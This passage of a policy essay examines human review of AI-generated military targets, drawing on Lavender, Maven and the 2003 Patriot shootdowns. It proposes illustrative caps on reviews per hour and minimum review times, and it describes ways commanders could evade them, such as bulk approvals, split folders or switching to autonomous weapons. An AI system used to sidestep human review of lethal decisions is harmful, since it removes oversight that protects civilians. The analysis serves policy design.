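The July bill in the last row would require those checks for five years and would exempt missile defence. It covers the evidence reviewers must consult but not how long they spend on it. Under the bill, an officer like B. would have had to consult a source other than Lavender's list. But the rule would have done little in Minab, where a reviewer who checked Maven's nomination against the main database would have found the same outdated entry. Catching that mistake requires a second source that is recent and independent of the first, whether or not AI produced it.

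In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) see important gaps in proposals by members of Congress to protect civilians. Enforcement may be one of these gaps. The committee relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

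None of these bills and texts, as published or as the press describes them, sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per reviewer. Classified orders or legal scholarship may contain such limits. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call for deliberate friction and staff rotation but give no figures for targeting.

Armed forces accept limits on working time when the danger is to their own people. The US Air Force normally requires aircrew to have twelve hours off duty before a flying shift. Commanders would find a similar rule for target reviewers familiar, and the case for it does not depend on how software works.

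### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 show why one minimum time cannot fit every engagement. Crews had about 15 seconds to decide, so if their decision had been locked for 30 seconds, the battery would have fired before they could object. Locking the launch for 30 seconds instead would have avoided this, but a ballistic missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second would have come 45 kilometres closer before the battery could fire.

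Waiting might have saved the British Tornado, however. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known this, and a real missile could have destroyed the radar and killed them while they waited.

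The board also found that the computer's criteria for recognising such a missile were much too broad for the weapons Iraq had. People had set those criteria in advance, when they had far more than 15 seconds to think. War on the Rocks describes automated air defences in general as completing engagements alone only within a narrow envelope and on parameters that a human has set beforehand. A required review should take place when people set the criteria, because an extra week does no harm then.

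In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended changing the Patriot missile battery's software, displays and training to give operators more control over how it works. It also recommended better identification of friendly aircraft. These changes would help a crew make good use of the few seconds it has, but could not give it more time.

Directive 3000.09 already exempts some human-supervised systems from its senior review if they protect occupied bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack. An exemption from a minimum review time should likewise apply only while an attack is under way. An exemption for a whole air-defence unit would also cover a strike on an enemy airfield that the unit had planned a week ahead.

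### What a workable rule would specify

A workable rule would have to set different requirements for different targets, because the time available and the evidence to examine vary so much. The table sketches such a rule, with hourly figures that are only illustrative.

| Target | Time available | What the reviewer must examine | Most nominations an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or aircraft that is attacking | Seconds | The firing criteria, in advance | No cap |
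| Vehicle or launcher that can move | Minutes | Live imagery, including any civilians nearby | 6 |
| Building or other fixed site | Days or weeks | A picture less than six months old, and a search for civilian use | 3 |
| Named person | Hours or days | Two independent sources on who the person is and what they do | 1 |

Reviewers may handle several kinds of target in one shift, so the cap needs a common unit. Let v be the number of vehicles, b the number of buildings and p the number of people that a reviewer has judged. The rule is then

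v/6 + b/3 + p ≤ hours spent reviewing.

Judging nine buildings and two people takes one reviewer five hours. At these rates, a thousand buildings for the first day of a campaign would take 333 hours, or about six days for a team of ten who each review for 5.6 hours a day. The 37,000 people marked by Lavender would have occupied about 220 reviewers for a month. Both demands are large, but an army that plans a war can meet the first, and the second is reasonable when the decision is whom to kill.

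A minimum review time based on the folder's contents would catch a reviewer who rushes several folders but stays within the hourly cap. At a reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a folder with a ninety-second video and 600 words of text takes about four minutes to review. The software could send any faster approval to a second reviewer instead of locking the approval button, without penalizing a first reviewer who was quick because they already knew the material.

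Rejections and requests for more information should have no minimum time and should not use up any of the reviewer's allowance.

Baggage screeners and mammogram readers showed no clear point at which their accuracy collapsed, so a rule could let reviewers stop whenever they need to and require a break after an hour with target folders or half an hour with live video. The case is stronger for limiting shifts to eight hours, with at least twelve hours off, because people who have missed a night's sleep are overconfident.

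The software would need to log when each folder opened, which items the reviewer looked at, the decision, and the name of anyone who overrode a limit. Planted errors would show whether the limits were working, but they take a long time to accumulate. If one folder in fifty contains a planted error and a reviewer judges three buildings an hour, the reviewer needs about 150 shifts to see 50 planted errors. Even then, a measured catch rate of 84% has a margin of about ten points either way, so it could barely be distinguished from the 69% of the more reluctant reviewer in the earlier example. A team of 30 would see 50 planted errors in a week, so they are better for judging a team or a rule than one person. An army would also have to ensure that no approved folder with a planted error could reach a weapon, most safely by using such folders only in a separate training queue.

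Someone must be able to waive the limits, but it should not be the commander who wants the target. A more senior officer could waive them for a single target or for at most a day, and send a written reason to an inspector outside the chain of command. If the waiver covers a whole opening assault, the reviewers should also take a short test before they return to normal work, in case they are still in the habit of rushing.

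### Enemy tempo and fleeting targets

Supporters of faster targeting argue that an army that pauses to check will lose to one that does not. The revised US doctrine gives the same reason for considering full autonomy. The argument is strong when each side is hunting the other's launchers and the slower side loses its own. It is weaker for a campaign like the one against Iran, where the attacker chose when to attack and had enough staff to review 330 targets a day carefully.

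Whether slower review reduces the number of strikes depends on what limits that number. If aircraft and munitions are scarcer than approved targets, a force can review targets in advance without carrying out fewer strikes, as long as someone looks again before the strike at anything that may have changed. If approvals are the limit, longer reviews mean fewer strikes unless the force adds reviewers.

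War on the Rocks argues that safeguards do not always come at the expense of tempo. It suggests using AI to challenge each recommendation in real time on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that software can rule out options before a commander sees them. An AI critic that reads the same folder would also miss a school that no document in it mentions. The proposal is most promising for finding contradictions between sources, similar to the function Palantir added after Minab.

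Some mobile targets will leave before a reviewer finishes, and a separate queue for them would help. Suppose one reviewer handles this queue, takes an average of five minutes per review, and is busy with it 30% of the time. The queue formula from the discussion of drone crews gives an average wait of about two minutes before a review starts. Ukrainian forces once hit a Russian launcher in 18 minutes, and about 8% of nominations would take longer than that from arrival to decision. The reviewer could spend the rest of the shift on fixed sites and set them aside when a mobile target arrived.

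When the target is a person, usually only his location changes quickly. Whether he belongs to an armed group does not depend on where he is, so reviewers can settle that days before the strike. Just before it, they need only confirm that he is the one in the house and count the civilians around him. The Israeli officers who described tracking men to their homes had to act quickly at the end, but Lavender's list had existed for days or weeks, which left time to check whether the men on it belonged to an armed group.

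### Idle waiting, evasion and harm from delay

A blank countdown fails as a minimum review time because reviewers can wait it out without looking at anything. A rule that requires them to open particular evidence is less open to this objection. Asking them to record one fact from each item, such as the date of the latest picture, would take a few seconds and make it harder to open a file and ignore it.

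Armies could also meet a cap on paper by changing what counts as a nomination. The bluntest way is to approve a whole list at once. If an officer's decision to accept Lavender's output counted as one nomination, 37,000 names would have used up one place in the hourly allowance. The rule would have to count every person and building that a strike is meant to hit. Armies could also divide a folder among three reviewers who each approve one part, so that nobody sees the whole. One named reviewer should therefore remain responsible for the complete case and have it counted against their allowance. A commander could also relabel a fixed site as urgent. The software can test such claims by checking how long the site has been in the database, since a building listed for three years is not a fleeting target.

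While a reviewer spends ten minutes on a mortar crew, the crew may shell a village or a platoon, and a rule that ignored this would deserve to be rejected. A minimum review time needs an exemption for defending troops and civilians under fire, as clear as the one for missile defence, with a review afterwards to confirm that there was an attack.

For most other targets, critics tend to count the strikes that slower review delays but not the sound targets that hasty review rejects. Suppose the earlier reviewer, whose d' is 2 after ten minutes and 1.4 after five, assesses 1,000 nominations, a tenth of them wrong. With ten minutes for each instead of five, the reviewer stops eight more of the wrong nominations and wrongly stops 73 fewer of the sound ones. The extra time adds up to 83 hours, or about one hour of work for each mistake avoided. Most of those mistakes are rejections of sound targets,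 which a commander would also want to avoid. Extra time brings these gains only while the reviewer is still learning from the folder.

Strict limits on human review could encourage commanders to do without the reviewer. If each reviewer may approve only three buildings an hour, a commander who is allowed to release an autonomous weapon that picks its own targets could use it to avoid the limit. The UN draft's cap on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake alone would partly close this loophole, as would requiring a named officer to sign a waiver for every strike without a human reviewer. Without either rule, a limit on reviewers might reduce the number of targets that any human checks.
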